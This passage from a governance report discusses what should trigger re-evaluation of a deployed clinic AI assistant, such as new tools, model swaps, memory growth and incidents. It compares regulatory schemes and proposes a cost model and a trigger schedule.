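A calendar trigger works without anyone having to detect a change, but it doesn't adjust for how much the system is used. An assistant that handles 30 messages a week would be tested after six months, and so would one that handles 3,000. Counting messages seems better. At 300 messages a week, the clinic assistant would handle 4,000 in about 13 weeks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues simulated a medical office over the same number of interactions and found that unsafe answers generally became more common as history accumulated.

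Incidents are rare, so near misses are a better trigger where somebody can count them. If a nurse catches nine out of ten dangerous drafts, there are nine near misses for every incident, and the provider can learn of a problem much sooner. A clinic that lets the assistant send replies by itself loses these warnings as well as the nurse's check.

Memory can grow without setting off any of these triggers except elapsed time and perhaps measured drift. A provider can add triggers based on the memory itself, such as the total number of notes, the first note of a new kind, or the share of notes that have changed since the last test. Under the sample certificate described earlier, notes expire after 180 days, so six months after any test the assistant holds none of the notes it was tested with.

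### What existing rules treat as a trigger

Several schemes already have rules for when a new evaluation is needed, though each covers something different. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter for companies that develop the most advanced models (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Its drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

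AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards. Its procedures for changed products are called "assurance continuity".

| Rules | Main triggers | Is a new tool a trigger? | Is memory a trigger? | Response |
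|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Material change in the model, its use or the evidence about it; serious incidents; six months for the most capable models | Yes, by name, if the change is material | Not by name | Full risk assessment, reusing earlier work that still applies |
| AIUC-1 | At least every three months | Unclear whether it brings the next test forward | Unclear | Tests by a third party |
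| FedRAMP | Class of change | Not by name, but a new outside AI service that affects federal data differently counts | Not by name | Nothing, notice afterwards, notice beforehand or a new assessment |
| Common Criteria | Changed product or environment; re-assessment is also possible without a change | Not by name; depends on its effect on security | Not by name | Maintenance for minor changes, re-evaluation for major ones |

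Only the EU Code mentions tools. Its examples of how a model can change materially are further training, "access to additional tools" and more computing power at the time of use. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish a full risk assessment before releasing it. The examples don't include memory, but a memory feature that materially changed a model's behaviour would presumably count too.

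The Code applies to models, so one clinic's notes would hardly matter under it. But one of its rules would suit the clinic assistant well. It requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and to reassess the model if one of them occurs. The assistant's provider could list "more than 5,000 notes" and "nobody approves the replies" as such conditions.

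FedRAMP used to have a much more sensitive trigger. A cloud provider with a government customer had to ask permission before significantly changing its own service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this one of the largest historical incentives for companies to create separate government versions of their services. The programme now relies mainly on notification, under rules that become compulsory for existing services during 2027. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four classes:

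- *Routine recurring* changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice.
- *Adaptive* changes require notice within ten business days afterwards. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an example, provided that it doesn't expose federal customer data to a new service.
- *Transformative* changes require notice 30 business days beforehand, again 10 business days beforehand, and after completion and verification. Examples include a new AI capability that trains on federal customer data.
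- A change of *certification class* requires a new assessment.

If the clinic assistant followed these rules, replacing its model might count as adaptive, and patients could use the new model for two weeks before the clinic heard about it. That may be acceptable for FedRAMP's purposes, since a 2025 FedRAMP text defines a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. But a new model could protect data as well as the old one and still be worse at triage.

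Common Criteria leaves more to judgement. The developer analyses the impact of a change, and if the change is minor, the certificate can continue without "detailed and costly re-evaluation" (Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme, *Assurance Continuity Guidance*, 2024). Deciding which changes are minor is difficult. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) simply assumed that national authorities could decide this consistently. For smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives examples of minor and major changes. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the current Swedish procedure, follows an international text from February 2024.

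Small changes can add up, so Japan's IPA adds a rule that a developer who has used maintenance several times must check the total change since the first certified version, as well as the latest difference. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) also covers re-assessment, which can apply to a product that has not changed. This is sensible because attackers learn new methods. But a new version or a changed environment is the usual trigger, and adding a note to the clinic assistant's memory does not create a new version.

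AIUC-1 relies heavily on scheduled testing. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside testers must check for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that works with the standard's makers, also describes quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Sensiba, which audits companies against the standard and so has a commercial interest in it, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs.

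A quarterly test of a clinic's assistant would cover what the assistant had remembered only if testers used the live assistant rather than a fresh copy. Zeltser, who writes about information security, advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. Buyers of an agent with persistent memory should also ask which memories the audit covered.

AI developers' safety frameworks can also set triggers for new evaluations. One framework hosted by METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, provides for lighter and full evaluations at specific points during development and deployment, much as the EU Code does.

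### Certificates for a level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) criticises versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for using a model's ability to complete certain tasks alone as a threshold for risk. An agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" would fall below such a threshold, although it is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

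They propose an "autonomy certificate", which would set the highest level of independence at which an agent may work. The five levels depend on the user's role:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver only resolves problems and signs off important actions.
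5. An observer can watch the agent or switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

To get a certificate, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before deciding.

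The certificate would apply to one technical specification (such as the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. If either changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates would go through a faster procedure. For example, Feng and colleagues say that a new tool for editing a database creates more situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could change how it divides work with the user.

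On its first day, the clinic assistant would probably be at level 4, because a nurse approved every reply. The assistant moved towards level 5 when the clinic let it send routine replies without approval. The first-day certificate missed both this change and the new booking tool, but an autonomy certificate would catch them.

Memory fits less well because it isn't among the examples of technical specifications, and if a certifier added it, they would have to consider renewal for each of the assistant's 22 new notes a day. Memory could also change the measured level. Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent without help, then with more and more help until it succeeds, and setting its level by how much help it needed. An assistant that had stored a nurse's answers to earlier questions would need less help in month six than on its first day, so it might be given a higher level.

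The certificate also measures how independently a system acts, not how well it does its job, so an assistant that always waited for approval would keep its level even if it misjudged half the urgent messages. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, so it is too early to say how often developers would have to renew a certificate.

### The cost of sensitive and loose triggers

If every new note required a test, a provider with 400 clinics would have to run 8,800 tests a day. Triggers that respond to small changes can also delay repairs. Suppose the provider learns that the assistant overlooks some descriptions of a stroke, and corrects the prompt the same day. If the error affects one message in 20,000, it will occur six times a week across clinics that together receive 120,000 messages a week. If the corrected prompt could not be used until a six-week reassessment was complete, the error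 would occur 36 more times.

CERRE warns that sensitive triggers could discourage improvements. They might also lead companies to save up changes for one large annual release, which would make it harder to tell which change caused a problem. FedRAMP's emergency exception lets providers make urgent repairs first, but they must then send the usual notifications and complete the appropriate assessment. This seems right for the stroke error, as long as the provider runs at least a quick test before making the change, because a hurried correction can introduce a new fault.

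Loose triggers have the opposite cost. With one test a year, a harmful change stays in use for six months on average before a test finds it, and for up to twelve. A simple model compares the two costs. Let a test cost $c$, let harmful changes arise at an average rate of $\lambda$ a month, and let each one cause a loss of $d$ a month until a test finds it. If the provider tests every $T$ months, the average monthly cost is

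$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda d T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}$$

Suppose a test costs £2,000, a clinic gets a harmful change every ten months on average, and each one costs £10,000 a month until it is found. The best interval between tests is two months. If harmful changes come only every 40 months, it is four months. A fourfold error in $\lambda$ therefore changes the interval only twofold, which is reassuring because no study described earlier measured $\lambda$ in a working system. The model assumes that a test finds every harmful change, and setting $d$ means putting a price on harm to patients.

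A provider can avoid much of the trade-off by letting even small changes trigger a quick check and reserving full assessments for changes that fail it. Shajari makes a similar distinction for agents' permissions, between changes that justify reviewing the evidence and the subset that turn out to affect what the agent should be allowed to do.

Suppose a provider makes 200 changes a year, of which 10 are harmful. A quick automated test flags 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. The provider then needs about 19 full assessments instead of 200, but the test misses one harmful change, which the provider has to catch through monitoring.

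### Responses short of full reassessment

The mildest response to a change is a partial retest, which repeats only the tests that the change could affect. If the clinic replaces its chest pain protocol, for example, the provider might rerun the test messages about chest pain and breathlessness. The provider could misjudge which tests to repeat, since a language model may use the new text in answers about other symptoms. Running a small random sample of the remaining tests gives some protection against this mistake.

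If a problem seems likely but nobody has confirmed it, the provider can restrict the assistant while testing continues. The restriction can be graded, as for Shajari's trading agent. The clinic assistant could stop offering appointments, or stop drafting replies and only sort messages for staff. If the restriction means that a nurse needs two extra minutes for each of 300 messages a week, the clinic loses ten hours of nursing time.

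Another response is to restore an earlier state. This works well for prompts and for models whose old version is still available. Restoring the memory from two weeks earlier, however, would delete about 300 notes, including accurate ones about changed medicines or phone numbers, so staff would have to check which to put back. A rollback also cannot undo what the assistant has done. If a bad note led it to give 15 patients appointments that were too late, somebody has to contact those patients.

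Suspending the assistant protects patients most from its mistakes, but only if the clinic can manage without it. A practice that has relied on the assistant for two years may no longer have enough staff to read every message promptly, so the certificate could require a tested fallback. If the cause is in one clinic's notes, suspending the assistant there is usually enough, but a fault in the shared model may justify suspending it at all 400 clinics. Under the EU Code, a company whose model poses an unacceptable risk must take measures that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

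A full reassessment makes sense when the old evidence no longer describes the system, or when nobody can find the cause of a serious failure. It may take months, so the provider usually has to combine it with one of the other responses.

The provider should decide how it will respond to each trigger before any occurs, because afterwards it will be under commercial pressure to pick the mildest response. It also needs to set the conditions for lifting a restriction in advance. Otherwise a clinic may stay on reduced service indefinitely, and its staff will have a reason not to report the next problem.

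### A trigger schedule for the clinic assistant

Suppose the assistant holds the sample certificate described earlier, which requires a nurse to approve every reply. The numbers in this schedule are illustrative.

| Trigger | Threshold | Immediate response | Before normal use resumes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Any tool outside the certified catalogue | Gate code blocks the tool; the rest continues | Provider tests ordinary and harmful requests with the tool and with used memories | Evidence that tools change behaviour; judgement on how many tests |
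| Model swap | Any new version, announced or detected | Keep the old version; if it is gone, no appointments, and a nurse sorts every message | All original tests, with memories from 40 clinics; no score more than two points below the original | Evidence that models react differently to notes; judgement on 40 clinics and two points |
| Six months of memory | 180 days since the last test, or 5,000 notes; first test after 4,000 messages | Normal use continues, but the assistant cannot exceed 5,000 notes | Partial retest on a copy of the clinic's memory; at most 8 misses in 300 urgent messages | Evidence that used memory matters; judgement on the dates and the 95% standard |
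| Monitoring alarm | One clinic's failure score reaches a level fixed in advance | No appointments at that clinic; a clinician reviews recent failures | Provider finds and corrects the cause, then passes a partial retest | Calculation for the false alarm rate; judgement on the 1% limit |
| Serious incident | One death or serious injury in which the assistant may have played a part | Suspension at that clinic; provider saves the state and checks other clinics for the same fault | Correction and partial retest if the cause is local; full reassessment if it is shared or unknown | Judgement |

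The limit is 8 misses because an assistant that recognised exactly 95% of urgent messages would have only about a 3% chance of missing 8 or fewer out of 300. But an assistant that recognised 97% would fail this test more than half the time, even though it meets the standard. The provider should therefore treat a narrow failure as inconclusive and test more messages, which is practical because software can check the results against agreed answers.

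Two triggers may occur together, and testing each alone could miss a problem. Suppose a vendor's new model arrives just as a clinic's six-month test falls due. The provider measures the share of urgent messages that the assistant misses in four combinations:

| | Empty memory | Six months of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 4% |
| New model | 2% | 9% |

With an empty memory, the new model looks as good as the old one. The notes in memory do moderate harm with the old model and much more with the new one. The provider could keep the old model for now, or find and remove the harmful notes.

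One serious incident is weak evidence about the overall failure rate. The 400 clinics handle about six million messages a year, so an assistant that contributed to serious harm once in a million messages would do so about six times a year. It might still be safer than the staff it assists. The schedule still requires a response to a single incident because the investigation may reveal a fault that other clinics share, and correcting it early could prevent another injury. Reporting deadlines may also leave little time to wait for more data. For models covered by the EU Code, a company has to send its first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death.

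The experiments described earlier support testing new tools, new models and used memories, but they give little reason to choose 180 days or 40 clinics. Those numbers are judgements, which a provider can gradually replace with its own data. If the assistant passes its six-month test at 60 randomly chosen clinics, the provider can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than about 5% of clinics. The provider could then move half the clinics, chosen at random, to a nine-month interval and compare how many faults the tests find in each group.
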